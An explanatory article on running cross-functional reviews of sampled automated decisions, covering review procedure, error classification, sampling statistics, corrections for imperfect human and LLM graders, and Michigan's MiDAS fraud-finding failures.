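# Cross-functional review of sampled automated decisions: how it is run and how it changes rules and models

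## What a review of sampled decisions is and how a meeting runs

In a sampled review, an organisation takes some of the decisions its software makes in bulk, asks people from several departments to judge them case by case, and changes the software, or the policy behind it, where they find a fault. An automated decision here is an outcome for a person, a transaction or an item that software produces, wholly or in part, without a human judging that case first. The software may apply rules, which are if-then conditions that people wrote or approved, or run a model, which is a program whose behaviour is derived from data. Many systems combine the two, with a model producing a score and a rule comparing it with a threshold, the value at which the outcome switches.

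The practice has a longer history among human officials. In 1973 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended statistical checks on decisions about benefits. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (ACUS, 2021) updated that advice. Both times, ACUS wrote for the human judges and examiners who decide claims, so only some of its advice fits software unchanged.

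*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations on government systems, gives a hypothetical example. An automated system assigns a loan applicant a credit score of 580, and the programme's rule lets an officer approve only scores above 580. The officer applies the rule and refuses the loan. The algorithm has in effect made the decision, even though a person made it official.

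The manager who owns that rule cannot tell from repayment records whether the refusal was wrong. Those records eventually show which approved loans she should have refused, because the borrowers miss payments, but a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. The score may include a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, the threshold may be too high, or the policy may not cover this applicant's kind of income. The refusal may also have been correct because the applicant was a poor risk. The log entry is the same in every case, "580, refused", so somebody has to open the file to find out which explanation applies, and open many files to learn how often each one does.

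### Approvals, appeals and audits

Unlike a sampled review, requiring an officer to approve each case covers every decision, but it is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The officer in the loan example cannot disagree with the system. An officer who can override the system's recommendation still needs time and a reason to do so, and she has neither when she faces a long queue of cases that mostly look fine. Even an attentive officer decides only the case in front of her, and nobody compares the cases. A fault that recurs in one refusal out of thirty can therefore pass through many officers, each of whom sees it once and takes it for a fluke.

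Appeals do bring cases together, but they are an unrepresentative sample. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report to ACUS with the same title as the recommendation, explain that people who win do not appeal, so wrongful approvals rarely come to light, and that people without money or a lawyer often let a wrongful refusal stand. They cite a study of quality review in which the error rate among unappealed cases was indistinguishable from the rate among all cases. Agencies also learn slowly from appeals. By the early 2000s the Social Security Administration (SSA), which decides American disability claims, had learned that its judges' decisions kept coming back from appeal for much the same reasons, and that sending them back had not significantly changed how the judges decided. ACUS therefore keeps quality review separate from appeals.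 Quality review is not mainly meant to correct individual cases, and a losing claimant cannot use it to attack a decision. Even so, Landau and colleagues suggest that agencies watch the volume and nature of challenges, because a high rate may point to a flaw in the system.

An audit before launch assesses whether the organisation should switch the system on. Even a thorough audit can go out of date, because the mix of applicants changes, a data supplier alters a field, or the legislature amends the policy. Such changes can shift the system's performance over time, which *Manage*, part of a playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls drift. Landau and colleagues want tests on real cases before launch, the same tests again after any non-trivial modification, and evaluation for as long as the system runs. Sampled review is one way to do that continuing evaluation.

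### From the scope to the verdicts

The review group, the people from several functions who will judge the cases, first writes down which decisions it will cover. For the loan programme, that might be every application the score rule touched in September, including approvals and refusals, whether or not an officer made the final decision. Excluding cases that involved an officer would exclude the applicant with 580. The scope should also include the inputs to each decision. Ho and colleagues want reviewers to examine the work of support staff as well as the judge's, since a review of the judge's work alone may miss where an error entered and who made it. In a loan system, the equivalents of support staff are the credit bureau's file, the application form and any program that reads uploaded payslips.

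Then the group draws its sample. In a random sample, cases are picked by chance with known probabilities, so the group can generalize its findings to all the decisions, within a margin of error that depends partly on the number of cases. A targeted sample consists of cases that already look suspect, such as those in a cluster of complaints from one town. The group can find faults quickly this way but can't tell how common they are. ACUS recommends combining several methods because each misses something.

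Each reviewer judges alone, against a written standard, and records a verdict and a reason before hearing anyone else's. Reviewers are as prone to automation bias as loan officers, and the simplest way to reduce it is blind review, in which the reviewer does not know what the system decided. It also helps to ask, for every file, which outcome the system's information called for and which outcome the facts call for, as far as the reviewer can now establish them. If the answers differ, the data is probably at fault. If they agree but the system decided otherwise, the problem is more likely in the rule, the model or the policy.

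Two people should review some of the cases. Ho and colleagues advise agencies to check that reviewers apply the standard in roughly the same way, either by reviewing the reviewers or by having them review each other. They also report that adjudicators get frustrated when they believe that reviewers score differently from one another. When software makes the decisions, there is no adjudicator to complain about inconsistent scoring, so the check is easier to skip.

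### The meeting

Suppose two reviewers have each judged the same 200 loan decisions (the numbers are invented). The chair compares their verdicts with the log and finds that both agree with the system on 176, both disagree with it on 14, and they split on 10. The meeting discusses the 24 decisions where at least one reviewer disagreed with the system. A careful chair adds a few of the 176 as well, because any mistake that both reviewers share with the system will be among those 176.

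When reviewers disagree on a case, each names the fact or the sentence of policy that decided it for her. This often resolves the disagreement. For example, one reviewer may realize that she overlooked a payslip and change her verdict, though the record keeps her original one. If both have the facts right and can each point to a passage of the policy, the group should avoid voting, because the policy doesn't settle the question and a majority of whoever attends the meeting is a poor way to settle it.

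SSA has a procedure for persistent disagreements, called the Appeals Council Feedback Initiative. A judge who thinks the agency's internal appeals body was wrong to send a case back can object, and the appellate judge who sent it back replies. If they still disagree, a panel of two managing judges from each level takes the case, and the appeals body discusses what the panel learned. Ho and colleagues report that participants credit the scheme with improving relations between the two levels. A similar procedure would be useful in a review of software because whoever settles a disagreement would see the reasons on both sides rather than only a tally.

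### Sorting errors by cause

Nobody can act on a count of wrong decisions alone, so SSA's appeals staff compiled the reasons cases came back. They identified 156 types of error in ten categories that follow the steps of a disability decision. Each type has a numeric code so that different people record the same error the same way. A loan programme can begin with far fewer types. Landau and colleagues list sources of error in automated systems, including poor training data, software that does not reflect the law, wrong data about the individual and a human who misreads an unclear recommendation. Ho and colleagues add ambiguous policy and inconsistent reviewers. For practical purposes, five causes cover most of these.

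| Cause | In the loan example | Remedy | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data | The score includes a stranger's debt | Correct the record, trace the source, find others with the same fault and decide them again | Operations |
| Wrong rule | The score is right, but applicants at 580 repay as well as those the programme approves | Move the threshold after testing the effect | Policy and risk |
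| Model error | The model scores one kind of applicant too low on correct data | Retrain the model, or send such applicants to an officer | Data science |
| Unclear policy | Reviewers cannot agree whether seasonal wages count as regular income | Decide the question, write it down, then change the software | Policy and law |
| Reviewer error | The reviewer missed a document | Correct the verdict and brief the reviewers | Chair |

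Some errors fit none of these rows. Landau and colleagues point out that a probabilistic tool will get a certain percentage of cases wrong even when everyone has done everything properly. The only way to fix a single case is to decide it again, but the group can ask whether the percentage is tolerable for a decision this important.

The sorting matters because a remedy for one cause can make another worse. Suppose the stranger's debt lowered the applicant's score from 640 to 580, and the programme responds by approving everyone above 570. She gets her loan, but another applicant, whose score the same fault lowered from 620 to 560, is still refused. Everyone whose true score is between 571 and 580 now gets a loan too, although no reviewer concluded that they should. Conversely, if the threshold really is too high, a team can spend a year correcting credit files and still refuse good applicants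 whose scores are accurate.

When a policy is unclear, there is no right answer yet to check the software against. An engineer who adjusts the model to count seasonal wages has made policy, probably without noticing. Through its reviews, SSA found that judges kept making errors on certain issues because the agency's own policy was ambiguous. It issued clarifications that, according to Ho and colleagues, let judges decide more consistently and accurately. More training on the old wording would presumably have helped little. Where a statute sets the test, the group has less freedom. Landau and colleagues give the example of "medical necessity", which applicants must be able to show through factors other than those a program happens to check. If reviewers keep seeing good evidence that the software has no field for, the rule is narrower than the law and somebody has to widen it.

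Reviewers' verdicts are attractive as training data because they are recent and already paid for. A model trained on them learns to predict what the reviewers would say. Mistakes the reviewers share are therefore more serious than their scattered slips, which mostly add noise. If the reviewers treat seasonal wages as no income at all, the retrained model will score seasonal workers low, and the same reviewers will agree with the system more often when they judge the next sample. The measured error rate falls even though the applicants do worse. Something similar happens when reviewers see the system's decision first and lean towards it, since the model then trains partly on its own past output. Ho and colleagues describe a similar problem among people, in which colleagues who review one another settle on a wrong reading of policy and approve each other's errors. A partial defence is to keep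 disputed cases out of the training data until someone with authority has resolved them, and to test the new model on cases judged by people outside the group.

### Changing the system and checking the change

The reviewers assign each error that calls for action to one named person and set a deadline. The change then goes through change control, the organisation's procedure for proposing, testing, approving, recording and, if necessary, reversing changes. A proposal for a new threshold, for example, would list the sampled cases that prompted it and the predicted effect. The tester runs the new rule on stored past decisions and lists every case whose outcome changes, in either direction, so that the approver can see who loses as well as who gains. Someone other than the proposer approves the change, and the organisation keeps the old version available in case the new one causes problems.

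A review depends on knowing which version of a rule or model made each decision. Otherwise, reviewers may spend time diagnosing a rule that has already been replaced. Landau and colleagues treat reproducibility as a condition of fairness to the applicant. When she challenges a decision, the same inputs must give the same output, so the organisation needs version control and thorough records, including the parameters of any trained model.

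Changing the rule doesn't help the people the old one refused. ACUS suggests that quality reviewers consider telling the officials who can remedy decisions already issued. This should be easier with software than with human judges, because a search of the log can list every case the faulty condition affected.

The group checks the effect in the next sample, which must come from decisions made after the change. It looks at the error code that the change should have reduced and at related codes, since lowering a threshold to stop wrongful refusals may cause wrongful approvals. The review standard must stay the same in the meantime. Ho and colleagues warn that pressure to show better accuracy can lead reviewers to relax their standard, and they cite an agency where this happened without a formal change. They suggest checking the standard against appeal results. If decisions that reviewers passed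 as error-free are sent back on appeal as often as unreviewed decisions, the agency may need to reconsider its standard.

### Who attends, who decides and what they write down

Someone from operations knows how cases arrive and what staff do with them, including undocumented workarounds. A lawyer can say which outcomes the law forbids or requires, and the policy owner can explain what the rule was for. A data scientist traces how the system reached its output and estimates what a change would do. Someone from risk asks how bad an error is and how many people it could affect. Landau and colleagues insist that managers who know a programme's law and policy work with technical experts at every stage, including assessment and revision after launch. They also want people affected by the system, or their representatives, to take part in that assessment, and they mention lawyers who handle challenges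 as useful because they see patterns across cases. For privacy reasons, an internal meeting on live files may have to get that perspective in some other way.

Ho and colleagues say a reviewer needs experience in the field, the respect of peers, and a willingness to exercise independent judgement. These requirements conflict, because insiders know the work but outsiders are freer to criticise it. ACUS adds that reviewers should not have to fear for their jobs because of the people whose work they review. For software, this suggests that the people who built the model should attend to explain it but not score the cases.

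Organisations should settle who may decide what before the first meeting. In one workable division, the group determines whether a decision was wrong and why. The person accountable for the rule decides whether to change it, and must explain in writing if she declines. The lawyer can stop a change that would break the law. Data scientists should not set the threshold alone, because it determines how many good applicants the programme will refuse to avoid one bad loan. Like setting the interest rate, that is not a technical question.

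The record for each case lists the information the system had, the version that ran, the automated decision, each reviewer's verdict before discussion, the final verdict, the cause and any dissent. ACUS asks for a similar record of human decisions, covering who decided and who helped, the history of the case including any appeal, the issues and how the adjudicator resolved them. The record of the meeting adds the actions, with their owners and dates. Ho and colleagues want agencies to publish such data without names, so that outsiders could check an agency's claim of 95 per cent accuracy.

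### Design choices from human adjudication

Human judges can decide the same kind of claim very differently. Ho and colleagues cite two in the same office, one of whom granted 89 per cent of claims and the other 19 per cent. A single version of a rule treats everyone in the same position alike, so any mistake it makes affects all of them. This changes how much weight to give several points of the advice.

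The question of how long reviewers should serve carries over almost unchanged. Permanent reviewers build up knowledge but can fall into groupthink or lose touch with front-line work. Temporary reviewers bring a new perspective and take what they learn back to their old jobs, but they leave as they become good at reviewing. ACUS accepts either arrangement or a mixture. It is firmer that reviewers need enough time, since those with production targets tend to neglect reviewing. Ho and colleagues point to SSA quality staff who struggled to complete reviews for that reason.

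SSA reviews decisions both before and after issuing them. Its regional staff sample cases before completion, and another review lets the agency correct a decision within 60 days of issuing it, before benefits begin. Ho and colleagues lean towards early review, partly because a judge who hears about an error months later has forgotten the case. That reason does not apply to software with a complete log, so the timing depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do before it is corrected. If the programme can reverse a refusal next week with little harm, reviewing it afterwards is good enough and delays nobody. If the decision cuts off someone's income, waiting is much harder to defend. SSA also gives its judges a program called Insight, which checks drafts for more than 30 kinds of possible error, such as a citation to a regulation that does not exist. SSA saw fewer errors and faster work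 after adopting it, though nobody had evaluated it rigorously.

Reviewers can judge a decision by predicting whether an appeal court would overturn it. Judges respect this standard because it has outside authority, and it allows for cases on which reasonable people differ. However, it tests only the outcome. ACUS recommends reviewing the reasoning as well, and the loan programme shows why. An applicant may have a false debt on file and also earn too little to qualify. Refusing that applicant is correct, but the same kind of error will wrongly disqualify the next applicant who earns enough.

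The advice for human adjudicators is that feedback should come quickly, include praise as well as criticism, and reach everyone who worked on the decision. Ho and colleagues found an agency that sent its error memoranda only to the judge, so the staff lawyers learned nothing from them. When software makes the decisions, praise is unnecessary, but the cases that reviewers found correct are worth keeping as tests for the next version. The feedback goes instead to the people who write the rules and manage the data, whom ACUS already lists among those who should hear about recurring problems.

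ACUS also warns against using review to influence decisions improperly. In the early 1980s, SSA's Bellmon Review initially selected judges who were particularly inclined to grant benefits, and litigation and political opposition ended the programme. The same bias could last for years in a review of software, because there are no judges under review to bring a lawsuit. A group that samples only approvals will find only wrongful approvals, and each correction will make the system a little harsher.

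### What AI guidance asks for after launch

NIST released its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 and is revising it, but has not yet published a successor. The framework's playbook covers much of the second half of the cycle. In *Manage*, NIST asks for a post-deployment monitoring plan that includes appeal and override, a way to collect user reports, and change management. It suggests keeping one database of errors and near-misses, with their severity and the response, and another of system changes, with the reason for each and how the organisation tested it. When an organisation has had to bypass or switch off a system, NIST advises analysing the root causes.

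*Manage* says less about the first half of the cycle. It does not prescribe how to draw a sample of decisions, who should judge them or by what standard, all of which ACUS covers for human adjudicators. NIST's later *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), based on a literature review and three workshops NIST held with practitioners in 2025, records repeated calls from those practitioners for guidance on monitoring methods. Some guidance is on the way. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to examine how monitoring and logging should change for AI incidents. In August 2026, NIST released a draft four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations, with comments open until 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

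## How to draw the sample and read the result

Suppose a lender's software approves 100,000 applications a month without review by an officer. The review group draws 400 of those approvals at random, judges each against the written standard, and finds 12 that the software should have refused. The error rate in the sample is 3 per cent, which would mean 3,000 wrong approvals a month. A different sample of 400 might have contained 8 errors, or 17, so the group also has to work out how far the true rate could be from 3 per cent.

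### What 12 errors in 400 cases can establish

The usual answer is a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. For small error rates the Wilson interval works well. If n is the number of cases, p the share judged wrong and z the value for 95 per cent confidence, 1.96, the two ends of the interval are

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] ÷ [ 1 + z²/n ]

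With p = 0.03 and n = 400, the part before the ± sign is 0.0348, the part after it is 0.0174, and the divisor is 1.0096. The interval therefore runs from about 1.7 to 5.2 per cent, or roughly 1,700 to 5,200 wrong approvals a month. A simpler textbook formula, p ± z √( p(1 − p)/n ), gives 1.3 to 4.7 per cent. That formula fails when reviewers find no errors, because it gives an interval from 0 to 0 per cent, as if the sample had proved that the software makes no mistakes.

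The width of the interval depends on how many cases people review and hardly at all on how many decisions the software made. Reviewing 400 cases out of a million gives nearly the same interval as reviewing 400 out of 100,000. To halve the width, the group needs to review about four times as many cases. For example, 48 errors in 1,600 cases would give an interval of 2.3 to 4.0 per cent.

This matters most when the group compares one month with the next. If the next sample contains 18 errors, the measured rate rises from 3 to 4.5 per cent, but the margin on that difference is about 2.6 points either way, so the software may not have changed at all. If a rule change halved the error rate from 3 to 1.5 per cent, the lender would need to review roughly 1,500 cases before the change and 1,500 after it to have a four-in-five chance of confirming the improvement. Many monthly reviews are probably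 too small for the before-and-after comparisons that managers want.

The interval accounts only for chance in which approvals are selected. It assumes that every approval had a known chance of selection, so somebody must first list them all, including those from an overnight batch or an old version of the rule. A program then picks 400 entries at random, and reviewers can't swap a long file for a short one. Reviewers must also account for missing files. If they cannot find 20 of the 400 files, and the other 380 contain the 12 errors, the true share of errors in the sample could be anything from 3 to 8 per cent.

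The result also applies only to decisions on the list from which the sample was drawn. A sample of approvals gives no information about refusals, and a bank that samples only its fraud alerts learns nothing about transactions just below the alert threshold, which need separate testing.

### Rare errors

A low error rate can still be serious if each error does great harm. If a share p of all decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains at least one wrong decision is

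1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, the group needs to review 299 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an error. If 0.1 per cent are wrong, it needs nearly 3,000. At that lower rate, the lender's software would make 100 errors a month, but the 400 cases sampled would include at least one only about a third of the time.

The same formula shows that a clean result proves little. If reviewers find nothing wrong in 300 cases, the error rate could still be about 1 per cent, because a system with that rate would produce a clean sample of that size about one time in twenty. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases. A report that says "no errors found" should therefore always include the number of cases reviewed.

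### Why complaints and appeals give no rate

Random sampling is inefficient at finding rare faults. Counting complaints and successful appeals instead costs nothing extra and uses cases that people have already picked out as suspicious, but it does not work for the lender's approvals, because approved applicants do not appeal.

Appeals are also a poor measure of the error rate among refusals, though the reason is less obvious. Suppose the lender refuses 10,000 applications, 500 of them wrongly. One in ten of the wrongly refused applicants appeals, as does one in fifty of the others, and every appeal reaches the right result. Of the 240 appeals, 50 succeed. Successful appeals are therefore 0.5 per cent of refusals and 21 per cent of appeals, while the true error rate is 5 per cent. If the lender simplifies the appeal form and everyone becomes twice as likely to appeal, the number of successful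 appeals doubles although the decisions are no worse. To calculate the error rate from either percentage, the lender would need to know how often rightly and wrongly refused applicants appeal, which it could learn only by checking refusals that nobody appealed.

Targeted samples have the same limitation. If reviewers check 100 approvals in which the payslip and bank statement disagree and judge 30 of them wrong, the other 99,900 approvals could contain 50 errors or 5,000.

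### Strata and weights

A stratified sample gets some of the benefit of targeting and still yields an overall error rate. The group divides the whole list into strata, or categories it can identify in advance, and draws cases at random from each. It can draw more cases from strata where it expects trouble or where mistakes are more serious, as long as it corrects for this oversampling when it calculates the overall rate.

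The lender might split its 100,000 approvals into 90,000 routine loans and 10,000 high-value ones, and review 200 of each. The reviewers find 4 errors among the routine loans and 20 among the high-value ones. Each routine loan in the sample represents 450 approvals and each high-value loan represents 50, so the errors represent 1,800 and 1,000 wrong approvals. That gives an estimated error rate of 2,800 in 100,000, or 2.8 per cent. The unweighted rate of 24 errors in 400 cases, or 6 per cent, is too high because high-value loans make up half the sample but only a tenth of the approvals.

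| Stratum | Approvals | Reviewed | Wrong | Rate | Estimated wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90,000 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 1,800 |
| High-value | 10,000 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 1,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 400 | 24 | 2.8% (weighted) | 2,800 |

The equal split makes the estimate of the overall error rate slightly less precise. Its margin is about 1.8 points, compared with 1.6 points for 400 cases drawn from the whole list, because half the sample comes from a tenth of the approvals. But the split gives the lender a narrower range for the error rate among high-value approvals, from 6.6 to 14.9 per cent. An unstratified sample would have included only about 40 high-value loans, and 4 errors among those would have given a range from 4 to 23 per cent. Which sample is better depends on which of the two rates the lender will act on.

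Stratification can also make a targeted search useful for estimating an overall rate. If the lender can list every approval with mismatched documents, reviewers can treat that list as one stratum and the remaining approvals as another, then sample randomly from both to estimate the rate across all approvals.

### Checking the reviewers

The arithmetic so far depends on the reviewers' verdicts being correct. One check is to have two people judge the same cases and see how often they agree, but the raw percentage is misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers each mark 10 of the same 100 approvals as wrong and agree on 90 of the 100. If each had picked 10 at random without opening any files, they would still be expected to agree on 82, because both would pass most of the files.

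Cohen's kappa removes this expected agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the chance that both reviewers mark a case wrong, 0.1 × 0.1, plus the chance that both pass it, 0.9 × 0.9, which makes 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Between them, the reviewers marked 15 approvals wrong, but they agreed on only 5 of those. If two reviewers each mark one file in 100 wrong, and choose different files, they agree on 98 per cent of cases but have a kappa slightly below zero.

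In the meeting in the previous section, two reviewers both rejected 14 of 200 loan decisions and disagreed on 10. If each reviewer rejected five of those 10, their kappa was 0.71. There is no natural cut-off above which a review becomes trustworthy. Careless reviewing or an unclear policy can lower kappa, and both reviewers can make the same mistakes even when it is high.

Blind review removes one source of shared error. If reviewers who can see "approved" on the file let a third of the wrong approvals through out of deference, a true error rate of 3 per cent among approvals will be measured as 2 per cent. The lender has to hide both the outcome and the score, and mix in some refusals, because reviewers will soon notice if every file is an approval. Comparing blind and unblinded reviewers on ordinary files would take a very large sample, because 200 cases per group are too few to distinguish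 a one-point difference from chance.

Seeded cases are more efficient for this. They are files whose right answer the organisation already knows, perhaps because a court settled it or a later investigation did, and the chair mixes them into the pile unmarked. The group leaves them out when it calculates the system's error rate and uses them to measure the reviewers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out a correction for imperfect graders, first published in 1978, that applies to human reviewers just as well:

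true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers mark wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound decisions that they mark wrong. If the lender's reviewers catch 45 of 50 seeded wrong approvals and mark 1 of 100 seeded sound ones wrong, the catch rate is 90 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent. The measured 3 per cent then becomes (3 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1), or about 2.2 per cent.

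This result is fragile because one false alarm in 100 is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.2 to 5.4 per cent, and a rate of 3 per cent would by itself account for all 12 errors that the reviewers reported. When real errors are rare, the review therefore needs many seeds, most of them sound decisions. Having someone else judge the 12 again takes less work and removes false alarms, but it can't recover errors that the reviewers missed. Invented seeds may also be easier to judge than real files, so a good score on them is probably an upper limit on how well the reviewers judge real files. Repeating comparable seeds over time lets the chair see whether the reviewers' standard is slipping, a problem that Ho and colleagues found in human adjudication.

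### Extending the sample with a language model

A lender that can afford 400 human verdicts a month can afford thousands from a large language model, which reads the file and the written standard and answers "sound" or "wrong". Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge and study it mainly for scoring other language models' answers, but the statistical methods apply wherever a cheap grader and an expensive one have judged some of the same cases.

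The raw share of decisions that the model marks wrong is too biased to use as an error rate. Lee and colleagues show that the direction of an imperfect grader's bias is predictable. When few decisions are wrong, the share is too high because even a small false-alarm rate applies to a large number of sound decisions. When most decisions are wrong, it is too low because missed errors outnumber false alarms. Grading more files narrows the interval around the estimate but does not remove the bias.

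Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human verdicts to estimate and subtract that bias. For an error rate the formula is

corrected rate = grader's rate on all cases + (people's rate − grader's rate on the cases that both judged)

Suppose the language model grades 10,000 of the lender's approvals and marks 5 per cent wrong. People also grade a random 400 of the 10,000. Of those 400, the model marks 22 wrong (5.5 per cent) and the people mark 14 wrong (3.5 per cent). The model overstates the error rate by 2 points, so the corrected estimate is 5 − 2, or 3 per cent.

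The estimate is not necessarily much more precise than the people's own 3.5 per cent. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains that the basic method can be less precise than the human verdicts alone if the two sets of verdicts are only weakly related. In the lender's case, the precision depends on how many of the 14 errors the model also caught. The 400 human verdicts alone have a margin of error of about 1.8 points. If the model caught all 14, the margin shrinks to about 1.4 points. If it caught 7, and its other 15 alarms were false, the margin grows to about 2.3 points and the lender would have done better to ignore the model. The model makes no difference to the margin if it caught about 12.

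A refinement called PPI++ gives the model's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how closely they match the human ones. If the model caught 12 of the 14 errors, the best weight is about 0.54. The estimate becomes 3.5 + 0.54 × (5 − 5.5), or 3.2 per cent, with a margin of about 1.4 points. When the model's verdicts are useless, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the lender's 400 human verdicts.

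That protection is incomplete, because the lender has to estimate the weight from the same scarce human verdicts. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for data that follow a bell curve, PPI++ beats the human verdicts alone only if the correlation between the two graders exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human verdicts. With 20 verdicts the correlation must be above 0.24, and with 400 only above 0.05. In theory, a review of the lender's size easily exceeds that threshold. But its verdicts are yes or no rather than bell-curved, and the correlation depends largely on 14 files, so a couple of changed verdicts would move the weight noticeably. Mani and colleagues also found that intervals tend to be too narrow when analysts set the weight and calculate the estimate on the same cases. They analyse a version that splits the human verdicts in half and uses each half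 to set the weight for the other.

The savings also have a more basic limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the grader is no more accurate than the system it grades, no unbiased correction of this kind can more than double the effective size of the human sample. For the lender, whose software is right about 97 per cent of the time, a model that agrees with people on 97 per cent of files or fewer could make 400 human verdicts worth at most 800. High agreement doesn't guarantee even a small gain, because a model that passed every file would agree with the reviewers about 97 per cent of the time and add no information.

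When Dorner and colleagues tested real models on public benchmarks, the best achievable gain was usually below a factor of two and often well below. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are now old. The proof remains valid as models improve because it concerns relative accuracy, but its condition may no longer hold. A current model that reads the whole file could well be more accurate than an old credit rule that uses five fields. If it made half as many mistakes as the rule, the maximum gain would be a factor of four. The lender can find out only by comparing the model with its own reviewers on its own files.

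Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same relationship to plan how many human reviews are needed. To match the precision of a given number of human reviews, an organisation that adds machine grades still needs at least that number multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between human and machine verdicts. In Kim's example, the target is 200 reviews and ρ² is 0.7. With 2,000 machine grades, 65 human reviews are enough, and no quantity of machine grades would bring the number below 60. For the lender, catching 12 of 14 errors corresponds to a ρ² of about 0.45, so with 10,000 graded files it would still need about 224 human reviews to match the precision of 400.

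Kim also recommends concentrating human review on the kinds of case where the model predicts human judgments poorly. An earlier study that Kim cites measured agreement between experts and models across 21 aspects of empathic communication, using a version of kappa. Agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, so one overall figure can hide a category in which the model is close to guessing. In Kim's calculations, stratifying this way modestly reduced the number of human reviews needed, by at most 12.9 per cent when the model was very good in one stratum and poor in the other, and by barely 2 per cent when the gap was smaller.

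The estimate depends on how the 400 human-checked cases were chosen. If they came from complaints, the model's bias on them may differ from its bias on ordinary files, in which case subtracting it would give a wrong estimate. Lee and colleagues prefer the 1978 correction because it stays unbiased when errors are more common in the checked cases than in the rest. On the lender's figures, with 12 of 14 errors caught, it gives 2.9 per cent. But it assumes the model's catch and false-alarm rates are the same in both groups, which is doubtful if the complaints involve unusually difficult files. Drawing the checked cases at random avoids this problem.

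Verdicts used to adjust the model's instructions shouldn't be reused to measure its bias. If a team adjusts the instructions until the model matches the reviewers on 400 files, and then measures bias on the same files, it will find less bias than there is on the rest. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping, and in their test on housing data it produced intervals that were too narrow and missed the true value too often. Reviewers also shouldn't see the model's verdict before giving their own. The method treats their verdicts as the truth, so any deference to the model or mistake of their own directly affects the corrected rate.

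### Michigan's fraud findings

Reviewers could have found the fault in MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, without any of these refinements. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using it in October 2013 to decide whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. A state report quoted in FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) described the system as designed to operate efficiently and without human intervention. Until August 2015, it issued many fraud findings that no employee had examined. The state demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds to collect.

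The agency later had people check the findings. According to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016), it reviewed 22,427 cases and overturned 93 per cent of them. At that rate, the chance that five findings drawn at random would all be sound is less than one in 500,000, and at least three of the five would be wrong 99.7 per cent of the time. If all five were wrong, which would happen about 70 per cent of the time, the Wilson interval for the error rate would run from 57 to 100 per cent. That interval is very wide, but it would be enough to justify stopping the fraud accusations.

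The final reversal rate was lower than 93 per cent. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reported that the computer alone had resolved 40,195 of the cases reviewed, and that staff reversed 85 per cent of those. If the first 22,427 cases are all among them, the reversal rate in the remainder was only about 75 per cent. The reviewers' standard may have shifted, or the first batch may have contained worse cases. Either way, the rate in a batch of more than 22,000 cases was 8 points from the overall rate, whereas a random sample of 400 would have had a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The argument for a small sample still holds, because at an 85 per cent reversal rate, at least three of five randomly chosen findings would be wrong 97 per cent of the time.

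Reviewers also need to decide carefully what counts as an error. The state said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. A reviewer who checked only for overpayment would have agreed with MiDAS in those cases, so the reviewer also had to check for evidence of intent. Northern Express described a woman with a part-time job who was paid every two weeks and reported half of each payslip as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and the system classified the mismatch as fraud.

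Reviewers would also have needed information from outside MiDAS. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes claimants' records that the new system could not read or that the agency had lost when it moved from its old mainframe. Faxed forms went into a separate document store that MiDAS could not access. A reviewer who checked a finding only against the data on the MiDAS screen might well have upheld it. Opening the document store or phoning the claimant would have revealed the problem.

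The later review also reversed 44 per cent of the findings in another 22,589 cases, which the computer had begun and then referred to an investigator. Human involvement in the original decision had therefore not been enough to prevent errors. The reversal rate was about half that of the computer-only cases, but the system chose which cases to refer, so the difference doesn't measure how much the investigators helped.

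Appeals gave the agency a warning but not a usable error rate. In all, 4,955 fraud cases were settled on appeal, and in another 62,784 people never appealed, so even if every appeal had succeeded, the agency could have concluded that only 7 per cent of its findings had proved wrong. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that fraud findings were upheld in only 8 per cent of appeals and treats that as an error rate of 92 per cent, which happens to be close to the result of the first review. But Open Minds also reports the state auditor's finding that the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations in 2014, so many could not appeal in time, and the appeals alone could not show whether those who never appealed had equally good cases.

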